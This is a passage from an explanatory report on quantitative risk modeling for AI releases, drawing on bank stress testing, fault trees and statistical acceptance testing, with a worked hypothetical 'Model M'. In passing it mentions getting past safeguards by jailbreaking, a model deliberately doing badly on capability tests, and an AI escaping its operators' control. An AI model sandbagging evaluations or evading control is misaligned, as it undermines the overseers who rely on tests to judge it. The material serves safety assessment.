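The other problem was the statistical model that predicted defaults from house prices and interest rates. OFHEO estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, even as lending standards changed. By the end of 2007, about 2% of the companies' standard 30-year loans were defaulting within two years, rising to 2.5% in 2008. The model predicted around 0.5%, even when Frame and colleagues gave it actual house prices. The old data also understated the danger of small down payments. Borrowers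 who put down less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who put down more than 40% in the old data, but 16 times as likely in data from 2001 to 2008.

To see how much each problem mattered, Frame and colleagues reran the test with changes. Re-estimating the model every quarter roughly halved its errors during the crash. Adding credit scores, local unemployment and whether borrowers had documented their income improved it further, and would have revealed a shortage of capital about a year before the collapse. Using the better model with the house prices that followed would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the collapse. That last result relies on hindsight, and Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO simply for choosing a scenario that turned out too mild. Requiring enough capital to survive a scenario so extreme that the companies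 could never fail might have cost more than it was worth.

The law required OFHEO to publish the whole test, including every scenario, equation and estimated number. Frame and colleagues suggest that this may be why OFHEO left the model unchanged, since any substantial change would have been administratively cumbersome. They do not show that the companies deliberately exploited the model, but the companies could have done so. The model did not include whether borrowers had documented their income, so buying more undocumented loans did not by itself raise the capital the test required. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed test than against a public one, although publication can make a test harder to change.

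The test also covered only the mortgages that the companies already had on the day of the test, but loans made in 2007 and 2008 did most of the damage. Evaluations before an AI release have the same gap if they cover only the model as it stands that day. Over the following year, users will connect it to new tools and find uses that nobody tried. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, recommends assessing the whole system, including tools and interfaces. To do that, the developer would have to guess what people will build.

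### Working backward from ruin

In a *reverse stress test*, a bank starts with a loss large enough to ruin it and works out what could cause that loss, rather than starting with bad conditions and calculating the loss, as in an ordinary stress test. British regulators began requiring reverse stress tests after the 2008 crisis, partly because banks had tended to choose scenarios they already knew they could survive. In its 2026 exercise, the European Central Bank told 110 banks to suppose that their core capital ratio had fallen by at least 3 percentage points, and to identify the geopolitical events that could have caused the fall.

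Engineers have long used a similar method called *fault tree analysis*. They start with an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and trace backward through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Jackson and colleagues cite the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of this method together with *event trees*, which run forward from an initial fault to its possible outcomes.

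Model M's developer could start with a pandemic that costs $1 trillion and ask how its model might have contributed. Most obviously, a malicious customer might have got past the classifiers. A thief might also have copied the model and run it on other computers without the developer's classifiers. Or an employee might have exempted a laboratory from the filters, and someone there misused the model. Even dozens of jailbreak tests would not assess the last two routes, though either could lead to the same loss.

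Working backward keeps a developer from considering only the scenarios that its existing tests cover. It does not estimate how likely each route is, and it can still miss routes that nobody thinks of. It also starts from a disaster of a fixed size, so the developer should repeat the exercise for smaller losses.

### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

Experts who choose a few scenarios by hand may pick ones that are alarming but nearly impossible, or miss a plausible one that would do more damage. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer et al., 2009) proposes a systematic alternative for banks. The bank defines the set of all scenarios plausible enough to consider, then searches the set for the one that causes the largest loss.

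They measure plausibility by how far a scenario is from the average, taking into account how the economic conditions usually move together. If x is a list of conditions, μ their averages and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances, the distance is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This is called the Mahalanobis distance. The bank chooses a maximum distance k and looks for the x with the largest loss among those with d(x) ≤ k.

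Suppose there are only two conditions, a rise in unemployment (u) and a fall in house prices (h), each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.6. The formula becomes

d = √[(u² − 1.2uh + h²) / 0.64]

A scenario in which unemployment and house prices are both 2 standard deviations worse than average has a distance of about 2.2. If house prices are instead 2 standard deviations better, the distance is about 4.5. Each movement is equally unusual on its own, but the second combination is much less plausible because unemployment and house prices rarely rise together.

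Now suppose the bank loses 1 billion dollars for each standard deviation of unemployment and 2 billion for each standard deviation of house prices. The hand-picked scenario, with both at 2, costs it 6 billion. Among scenarios within a distance of 3, the worst has unemployment at about 2.4 and house prices at about 2.9, and costs 8.2 billion. House prices account for about 5.7 billion of that loss, so reducing mortgage lending would help the bank most.

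The calculation needs a reliable Σ, and estimating one takes a long record of how the conditions move together. Nobody has such a record for biological attacks or loss of control. A developer can still use the idea by defining plausibility in words. It might consider every attack that five people with undergraduate training, a million dollars and six months could attempt, then have its testers look for the most harmful one. The answer would depend heavily on these limits, so before relying on it the developer would need to know whether a sixth person or another million dollars would make the attack far worse.

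### Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats

Anthropic has published the reasons it uses for choosing which threats to prioritize. In an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gives four criteria:

- The potential damage should be high, and reasonably likely to occur.
- AI should clearly add to the risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create.
- The threat should make sense in light of history. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
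- Some additional factors count, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether the threat would arrive without much warning.

For Model M, the criteria would probably exclude fraud, which is common but causes comparatively little damage according to the table. A biological attack would cause enough damage to qualify, but large ones have been rare, so including it depends on the argument that AI removes an obstacle that used to stop people. Including loss of control depends even more on this exception to the historical test, because it has almost no precedent. The test is a useful check against far-fetched scenarios, but it works least well for the newest threats.

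Anthropic argues that focusing on a few threats produces better safeguards and analysis than spreading its staff across many. That supports studying those threats first, but it is a poor reason to leave the others out of the total expected loss, where an omitted scenario counts as zero. Twenty omitted threats, each with the same expected loss as Model M's fraud row, would together add 4 billion dollars to the total, more than the biological attack. A developer could study its priorities in depth and still add one row with a rough estimate for the rest combined.

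### Overlaps and gaps

A longer list can also include the same disaster twice. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalog of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries. Overlap does little harm in a catalog, but it makes the total too high when the risks are added together.

Suppose attacks on power grids account for half of the 2% probability listed for an infrastructure cyberattack involving Model M. If another team adds a separate row for power grids, with a probability of 1% and a loss of 50 billion dollars, the expected loss rises from 6.2 to 6.7 billion dollars even though the danger has not changed. The developer can keep the new row, but must then reduce the original row's probability to 1% and rename it "other infrastructure".

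Some overlaps are harder to see. If an AI system escapes its operators' control and releases a pathogen, both the biology team and the loss-of-control team may count the event. A simple way to prevent this is to sort every event by a single feature, such as who starts it, which would put this one under loss of control. A developer can account for sabotage either by giving it its own row or by raising the probabilities of the catastrophes it makes more likely, but doing both counts the same harm twice.

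If a criminal gang attacks a power grid and an unrelated group releases a virus in the same year, the losses add up, and leaving one out would underestimate the total.

Missing scenarios can be harder to find than overlapping ones. One way to look for them is to make a grid, with who or what might start the harm along one side (a malicious customer, a careless one, a thief, the model itself) and what they might damage along the other. Assessors then need to add a scenario to each empty box or give a reason for leaving it empty. Jackson and colleagues describe a more detailed version from Wisakanto and colleagues, who sort an AI system's features into its capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it can affect. Assessors trace paths forward from the features to possible harms and backward from the harms to the features. They consider harms the system could cause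 through its capabilities and also through incompetence, which tests of dangerous capabilities can easily miss.

Model M's list leaves out some levels of severity as well as some kinds of threat. Its only loss-of-control scenario costs 2,000 billion dollars. An episode like the break-in at Hugging Face fits none of the four rows, since it was neither an infrastructure attack nor a catastrophe. Splitting loss of control into a small and a large version would cover such incidents. The small version might also happen often enough for the developer to count cases and learn from them.

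### An allowance for what nobody has listed

Even a careful search will miss some threats. Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard methods of nuclear and aerospace engineering assume people can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, and that this assumption does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. A combined risk estimate that includes only the listed threats will therefore be too low, unless those threats are overestimated by enough to compensate.

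The allowance for unlisted disasters could be a fixed percentage, like the extra 30% in OFHEO's test. For Model M, this would raise the expected loss from 6.2 to about 8.1 billion dollars. But a developer could reduce the allowance by listing fewer scenarios. Leaving out the biological attack would cut it from about 1.9 billion to 1 billion dollars, even though an unlisted disaster would then be more likely.

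A separate row for unlisted disasters avoids this problem. If the developer assigned a 0.1% chance to one costing $1,000 billion, the expected loss would rise by $1 billion, to $7.2 billion, however many other rows there were. Better still, the developer could increase this allowance whenever it found that it had missed a scenario. To check, it could write down its scenarios before each release and count how many of the serious incidents over the next year fitted one of them. If half did not, a small allowance would be hard to defend.

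Such a record would contain few entries for years, and small surprises may not help much in predicting large ones. The number would still be partly a guess, and a company eager to release its model could choose a convenient one. But leaving the row out amounts to guessing zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks have extensive records of past losses. Frame and colleagues used a database covering about 40 million active mortgages, and could check OFHEO's predictions against what borrowers actually did. AI developers have only a few serious incidents to study, mostly recent, and no record of the largest disasters on their lists. Since OFHEO went badly wrong even with years of good data, developers should not expect even a carefully drawn list of threat scenarios to be right the first time.

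The other difference is that attackers can respond to the list. A criminal may well choose a method because the developer neglected it. Recessions do not arise this way, although bankers may adjust their loans to suit a stress test. If Model M's developer strengthened its filters against biological weapons, some of the people it stopped might turn to chemical ones, which the list does not cover. The developer would record the fall in biological risk but miss the rise in chemical risk. It therefore has to review the list whenever it changes its safeguards, as well as when it has a new model.

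Adaptation also weakens the case for publishing everything. The Fed can describe its hypothetical recession in full without making one more likely, but a detailed account of how to get around a developer's safeguards could help someone do it. A developer could publish the types of threat, the assumed resources of the attackers and the size of the losses, and show the detailed steps and test questions only to outside evaluators who agree to keep them secret.

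For the same reason, searching for the worst plausible scenario may suit AI better than banking, despite the lack of data. A bank that plans for the worst recession in a plausible set may be too cautious, because that recession is only one of many that might occur. But an attacker who can try several methods and keep the one that works is also searching, so a developer that tests only a few typical attacks will probably underestimate the attack he finds.

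## Estimating a probability and a loss for each scenario

To estimate the risk of a blackout from a model's score on a hacking test, a developer has to describe how an attack would unfold, estimate how often it would succeed without AI, judge which steps the model makes easier, allow for safeguards and estimate the damage. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on what it means.

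One of the first detailed attempts came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, the second paper multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. FAIR, an older framework for cyber risk, has a similar structure, but SaferAI also tried to work out how each quantity changes with an AI model's abilities.

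### A ransomware attack without AI

Murray and colleagues work through one example in full, in which criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in public-facing software, copy the data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. In the baseline, AI gives these groups no real help.

Nobody publishes a count of such groups. Murray and colleagues began with an estimated 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who use ransomware that other gangs supply. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size, that 80 of those attacked companies of the right size, and that 32 of those both stole and encrypted data. They estimated that about 10 of the 32 would get in through software flaws. Their plausible range for that final estimate was 1 to 40. They chose 200 attempts per group per year after three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400.

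An attack has nine steps that can fail, from the first break-in (60% likely to succeed) to the final encryption (80%). No step is a long shot, since the hardest has a 50% chance, but an attacker has to get through all nine, and the product is only 6.4%. Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous steps, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery and lost business. The baseline is therefore

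10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransoms this implies to cover all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransom payments for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but errors in two factors can offset each other and leave the product about right.

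### From a test score to a step in the attack

Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with two tests, Cybench (hacking puzzles from competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws that people had found for rewards). They asked experts to imagine that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, then to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step. Each expert did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that anyone could convert a new model's score into a probability without consulting the experts again. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried the method on a single step.

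The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then answered again. The ransomware model alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. Repeating this for the other eight kinds of attack would have taken months, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security specialists instead, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

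Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests he was paying attention, though an expert can spot a planted error more easily than an honest estimate that is wrong.

The link between the tests and the attack is weak in places. Neither test covers ransom negotiation, so Murray and colleagues tied that step to Cybench, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles. Some experts also argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, once the most active gang, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and hacking tests don't measure whether someone can pay it.

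The method assumes that a model that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, but the best BountyBench result at the time did not fit this pattern. An OpenAI system had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. As a workaround, the researchers added the ranks to get 113 and treated the result as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. The system therefore counted as unable to solve the 15th task, although it had solved three harder ones.

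### What the nine models produced

With the AI of October 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine kinds of attack, most in phishing by amateurs. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for state espionage. Murray and colleagues offer two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some very high values and so lowered the average for a reason unrelated to AI's effect on crime.

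For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the central 90% of estimates ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold difference. For a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests, they ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges overlap from $30 million to $1.75 billion, and the uncertainty about either AI is much larger than the estimated difference between them.

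These ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor and multiplies the values together, many times over. Each round takes all its values from the same expert, because mixing experts would let an optimist's low guesses cancel out a pessimist's high ones.

The ranges above also come from the simulated experts, whose estimates were probably too low. On the one model that human experts also assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and in some comparisons the human experts' estimated increase in damage was more than ten times the AI's.

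Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and find weak points. The figures describe average yearly damage, so they do not show how bad a rare year could be. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and they are based on AI systems that are more than a year old and far weaker at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. The method is more useful than its first results because people must write down each assumption, which lets others dispute it.

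### Model M's cyberattack row, step by step

The same approach can produce the estimates for the infrastructure cyberattack in Model M's table, a 2% probability and a $50 billion loss. The numbers below are invented. Suppose five groups are able and willing to attack a large power grid.

| Factor | Without AI | With unrestricted Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, all groups | 10 | 20 |
| Attacker enters the office network | 20% | 45% |
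| Attacker gets from there to the control systems | 10% | 20% |
| Attacker causes a blackout | 50% | 50% |
| Blackout grows into a $50 billion disaster | 10% | 10% |
| Expected disasters per year | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The developer's tests mainly help estimate the probabilities in the second and third rows. The developer could estimate these by having the model attack simulated networks and asking experts to judge how much harder a real grid would be to attack. The last two probabilities depend on the grid's equipment and operators, so the developer would have to ask engineers about those probabilities.

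Model M without safeguards adds 0.08 expected disasters a year. Suppose that safeguards stop three-quarters of attackers from getting its full help. The model then adds 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 expected disasters a year, or an average of one every 50 years. This is an expected number of events, not a probability, but the two are nearly equal for rare events. With 0.02 expected disasters a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1.98%. The difference matters for common events such as ransomware attacks. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, so the chance of at least one is practically 100%, and the developer would do better to estimate the total loss for the year.

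The safeguard figure is the least certain number in the calculation. If each jailbreak attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, as in OpenAI's test of Astra, and attempts were independent, an attacker would get through 23% of the time with three tries and 59% with ten. How much other safeguards lower these figures depends on how long an attacker can keep trying before someone notices. The calculation also assumes that blocked attackers gain nothing, although they could still use the model for ordinary programming.

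The 2% is Model M's risk relative to a world without AI, so it isn't the marginal risk. If a freely available model had already raised the expected number of disasters from 0.01 to 0.05 a year, Model M with its safeguards would add only 0.01.

The $50 billion loss is the sum of three estimates. A blackout affecting 30 million people for ten days, at $100 per person per day, would cost $30 billion in lost output. Repairs might cost $5 billion. If 1,500 people died, and the developer valued each death at $10 million, that would add $15 billion.

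### What a test can rule out

Suppose Model M tries 100 times to reach the control systems in a simulated network and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model fails all 100 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%, because a model with a higher rate would fail all 100 less than 5% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

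The trials must also be independent. If the developer ran ten tasks ten times each, and the model always failed or always succeeded on a given task, the 100 trials would count as only ten, and the upper bound would be 26%.

In either case, the bound applies to the success rate on the test tasks, not to the chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe could be much lower, because an attacker must also complete the other steps. But it could be higher if real networks are easier to attack than the test tasks or if attackers have better tools. Attackers can also keep trying, and at a success rate of 3%, someone with 100 independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

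The same arithmetic shows that history is little help in estimating the probability of the rarest disasters. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on their baseline rate. If no attack as large as the one in Model M's scenario had happened in 50 years, and conditions had stayed the same, the bound would be about 6% a year, which is 20 times the 0.3% in the table. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, so its 0.1% has to come entirely from judgments about how a model might behave and who could stop it.

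For biology, researchers can at least start from an uplift study. Murray and colleagues describe how Luca Righetti starts with a hypothetical result, such as AI enabling another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. This estimate is still a judgment, but other experts can see it and propose a different number.

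Two common problems, saturation and leaked answers, make these estimates worse. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Murray and colleagues excluded saturated tests for this reason. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as capable as the hardest task requires, but not how much more capable it is. The score can also overstate the model's capability if the answers leaked into the training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench.

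The other problem is weak elicitation, meaning the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. They may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time, or the model may have deliberately done badly. If better testing would have raised the chance of entering the office network from 45% to 60%, the probability of Model M's cyberattack would be about 2.75% instead of 2%. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would matter more than any other factor if risk models included it explicitly, because weak testing lowers the estimates in every scenario. A developer can check for weak elicitation by repeating a test with much more effort. If the score keeps rising, the first result was only a minimum, and the developer needs a safety margin.

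### Putting deaths and dollars on one scale

Murray and colleagues measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, though they acknowledged that cyberattacks can also kill people. This leaves out fairly little of the harm from ransomware, but most of the harm from a pandemic might be deaths, so the estimate depends heavily on how the developer converts deaths into dollars.

Economists usually convert deaths to dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, which they infer from the small risks that people accept for money. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000 a year, they are valuing a statistical life at $10 million. US government agencies have used values of about that size or somewhat higher. At $10 million per death, the $1,000 billion loss from Model M's biological attack is equivalent to 100,000 deaths with no other damage.

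A developer could instead convert every loss into deaths, or into years of healthy life lost, which gives more weight to the deaths of young people. But it would still need an exchange rate to decide how many deaths are equivalent to a $30 billion loss of output.

Another way is to ask the people making the decision to compare disasters, for example by asking how many $50 billion blackouts would be as bad as one biological attack. An answer of 20 gives the $1,000 billion in the table. An answer of 100 would raise the loss to $5,000 billion and Model M's total expected loss from $6.2 billion to $18.2 billion. Reasonable people could give either answer, and more testing could not settle which is right.

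Loss of control is the hardest scenario to convert into a dollar loss. If it led to human extinction, multiplying eight billion lives by $10 million would give $80,000 trillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output. The $10 million figure comes from workers accepting small risks, so it has little meaning on that scale. Even at a probability of 0.1%, this row would add $80 trillion to the expected loss and make the other rows negligible. The $2,000 billion assigned to loss of control can therefore only describe a disaster from which the world recovers.

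There is a good case for not putting a price on some harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal, which an organization can adopt without pricing a life. Jackson and colleagues read the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons as going further and treating some risks as intolerable, however well they are managed.

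The drawback is that the developer still has to make one decision. If it releases a model for its benefits even though the model might kill people, it has accepted a trade between lives and benefits, whether or not it wrote down a price. A sensible compromise is to report both the total and its parts. For the cyberattack, the parts are $35 billion in economic damage and 1,500 deaths. Readers who reject the $10 million figure could then substitute their own, and the developer could set a separate limit for harms it refuses to price, such as extinction.

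### Why "low" and "high" do not add up

With numbers this uncertain, a developer might prefer to rate each scenario's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. Many organizations do this with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. They often turn the ratings into scores of 1, 2 and 3, then add or multiply the two scores for each scenario.

Suppose that for Model M, a low likelihood is below 1% and a high likelihood is above 10%. Suppose also that a low-severity loss is below $10 billion and a high-severity loss is above $500 billion.

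| Threat scenario | Likelihood | Severity | Scores added | Scores multiplied | Expected loss (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale fraud | High (3) | Low (1) | 4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Infrastructure cyberattack | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Biological attack | Low (1) | High (3) | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Loss of control | Low (1) | High (3) | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |

Adding the scores makes all four scenarios look equally bad, although the expected loss from the biological attack is 15 times that from fraud. Multiplying the scores ranks the cyberattack first, when it should be third.

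The scores can also lead a team to prioritize the wrong safety work. Cutting the probability of the cyberattack from 2% to 0.9% would halve its multiplied score, from 4 to 2, and lower the expected loss by $0.55 billion. Halving the probability of the biological attack would lower the expected loss by $1.5 billion but leave its score unchanged, so a team that wanted better scores would work on the cyberattack.

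Averaging fails because the labels "low", "medium" and "high" give only an order and don't determine which numbers to use. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 preserve that order, but so do 1, 10 and 100. On the first scale, one low and one high risk have the same average as two medium risks. On the second, the average of the low and high risks is about five times as large as that of the two medium risks.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices do especially badly when the likely harms are small and the unlikely ones are large. They can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Model M's scenarios follow this pattern, as do the real dangers that developers test for.

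Labels cause less trouble when each one stands for a published range of numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues summarize, define each likelihood level as a range of odds spanning orders of magnitude. A developer that did not trust the figure of 0.3% for a biological attack could give a range from 0.1% to 1%. With a loss of $1,000 billion, the expected loss would be between $1 billion and $10 billion. The developer could then add the low ends of all the scenarios' ranges, and separately the high ends, to get a range for the total expected loss.

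## Requiring every scenario to pass on its own

A developer can set a separate limit for each threat scenario and release the model only if it stays within every limit, which avoids the need to combine its estimates. This is a *veto rule*, because a single failure stops the release. OpenAI's 2023 highest-score rule was a version of it, and Google DeepMind's separate safety cases work in much the same way.

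Suppose Model M's developer accepts a yearly probability of up to 25% for large-scale fraud, 2.5% for an infrastructure cyberattack, 0.5% for a biological attack and 0.2% for loss of control. Model M's figures are 20%, 2%, 0.3% and 0.1%, so it passes. If the figure for a biological attack rose to 0.6%, the developer could not release the model without more safeguards, however good the other three results were.

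### The case for separate limits

Under the veto rule, a developer does not have to measure every harm in the same unit. It can set the limit for fraud in dollars, the limit for a cyberattack in hours without electricity, and the limit for a biological attack as a probability, without deciding how many blackouts are as bad as one epidemic. The limits still reflect some view of which harms are worse, but people can argue about each limit separately.

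The rule also prevents a developer from offsetting greater danger in one area with greater safety in another. Established risk management sometimes allows such trades. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organization may accept a higher risk in one place if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. For Model M, eliminating fraud would lower the expected loss by $0.2 billion, enough to offset a rise in the probability of a biological attack from 0.3% to 0.32%. But the people spared from fraud are not the people who would die in the epidemic. The fraud estimate is also much more reliable than the biological one, so the developer would be accepting a loss it can barely measure in exchange for a fairly certain gain.

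Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Under the veto rule, it does, which is easy to defend if the limits are sensible. It is much harder to defend the rule's other implication, that a model is acceptable whenever each of its risks is acceptable.

### Rating a model by its worst scenario

A developer can apply the same rule by rating every scenario on one scale and giving the model the highest rating. The highest rating is within the limit exactly when all the ratings are. But this version requires a 6 for fraud to mean the same as a 6 for a pandemic, which brings back part of the problem of a common unit.

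*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, and uses the highest rating when ratings differ. Assessors give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8, and a fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Most likelihood levels cover a tenfold range of odds. If several scenarios involve the same group of AI system features, the group gets the highest of their risk levels, so that the worst pathways are "not diluted by averaging or lower risk alternatives". If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they also use the highest estimate.

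Applied to Model M, with severity based on the dollar losses, the method gives these ratings:

| Threat scenario | Severity level | Likelihood level | Risk level | Expected loss (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale fraud | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Infrastructure cyberattack | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Biological attack | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2.0 |

The cyberattack therefore gives Model M an overall rating of 7, although the biological attack has three times the expected loss. Severity level 4 runs from $40 billion to $35 trillion, so a $50 billion blackout and a $1 trillion epidemic count as equally severe. The $40 billion may be a misprint for $400 billion, since level 4 starts at 40,000 deaths and the levels on either side work out to $10 million per death. If level 4 started at $400 billion, the cyberattack's rating would drop to 6, tying with the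 biological attack and loss of control. A developer that focused its safety work on the top-rated scenario would therefore be relying heavily on where level 4 begins.

Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest rating as the overall rating, but they also publish a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. They warn that reducing an assessment to one number hides how the risks differ and interact. The grid shows whether one scenario or ten reached the top level, while the overall rating would be the same in either case.

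### How an average can hide a danger

The usual alternative to taking the highest rating is a *weighted sum*, in which assessors multiply each rating by a weight for its importance and add the results. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI systems in operation, combines a score for likelihood and impact with five other scores. Each score is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average.

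Suppose one model scores 0.1 on three scenarios and 1.0, the worst possible score, on a fourth. With equal weights, its average is 0.325. Another model scores 0.4 on all four. Judged by its average, the first model looks safer, despite its score on the fourth scenario. A veto rule with a limit of 0.5 on each scenario would stop the first model and pass the second.

*AURA* (2025), a framework for rating the actions of AI agents, keeps the weighted sum but also reports the variance of the scores. In the example, the variance is about 0.15 for the first model and zero for the second. A low average with a high variance is a warning that one or two items account for most of the danger. This is useful, but the developer still needs a rule for what to do when the average is acceptable but the variance is too high.

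Expected loss is also a sum, but large dangers are less easily hidden in it because it has no upper limit. A disaster a hundred times as bad as another may score only slightly higher on a scale that stops at 1, but it counts a hundred times as much when losses are measured in dollars.

A method described as worst-case can also contain an average. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for the EU's Code of Practice that offers both mean and worst-case scores. In the worst-case setting, the tool takes the model's lowest safety score on each test item across several conditions, then averages those minimums over a group of items. If nine items score 100 in every condition and a tenth falls to 0 in one condition, the group's worst-case score is 90.

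### Passing a dangerous model

A developer doesn't know the true probabilities and has to judge from tests whether a model is within each limit. It can err by passing a model that is over a limit or by stopping one that is within all of them.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, analyzed both mistakes for manufactured goods. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colorfastness and flammability. Suppose a buyer accepts only fabric that passes all nine tests, each run at a 5% error level, so that fabric below a standard has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. Berger showed that the chance of accepting fabric that falls short on any standard is still at most 5%, even without correcting for the number of tests.

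The proof is short. Suppose a model is over its limit for cyberattacks. To be released, it has to pass every test, including the one for cyberattacks, so

P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the cyberattack test) ≤ 5%

The same argument works for whichever scenario is over its limit, whether or not the tests are independent. This helps because nobody has a good statistical model of how results on virology exams relate to results on simulated break-ins. Requiring every scenario to pass on its own is known in statistics as an *intersection-union test*.

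The error rate reaches 5% only in the worst case, when one scenario is barely over its limit and all the others are safe enough to pass almost certainly. If two scenarios were barely over their limits and their tests were independent, the model would pass both only 0.25% of the time. *Familial inference* (2022) describes such tests as generally conservative, meaning their actual error rate is usually lower than the stated one.

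The veto rule does not need the correction for multiple tests that drug trials often need, because each added test gives a dangerous model another chance to fail. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes a trial in which success on any one of several measures would count as evidence that a drug works, so each added measure gives a useless drug another chance to succeed. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favoring the drug, the chance of at least one false success is about 5% for two independent measures, 7% for three and 22% for ten.

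Software companies face both cases when they compare two versions of a product. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) requires stricter individual tests when a company is looking for an improvement in at least one measure. It requires no such adjustment when the company must show that no measure has become unacceptably worse, which is closer to an AI developer's problem.

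The 5% guarantee holds only if the model gets one chance at each test. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that no correction is necessary because there is only one opportunity to make the error. If a developer repeated a failed biology test with new tasks and accepted any pass, three independent attempts would raise the chance of a false pass from 5% to 14%. Developers have good reason to test again after improving a safeguard. But if the improvement did nothing, the new test is just another attempt, so a developer should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow.

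The guarantee also covers only chance variation in the results, not errors caused by weak elicitation or unrealistic tests. It gives the chance that a dangerous model passes, not the chance that a model that passed is dangerous, which depends on how often developers build dangerous models.

### Stopping a safe model

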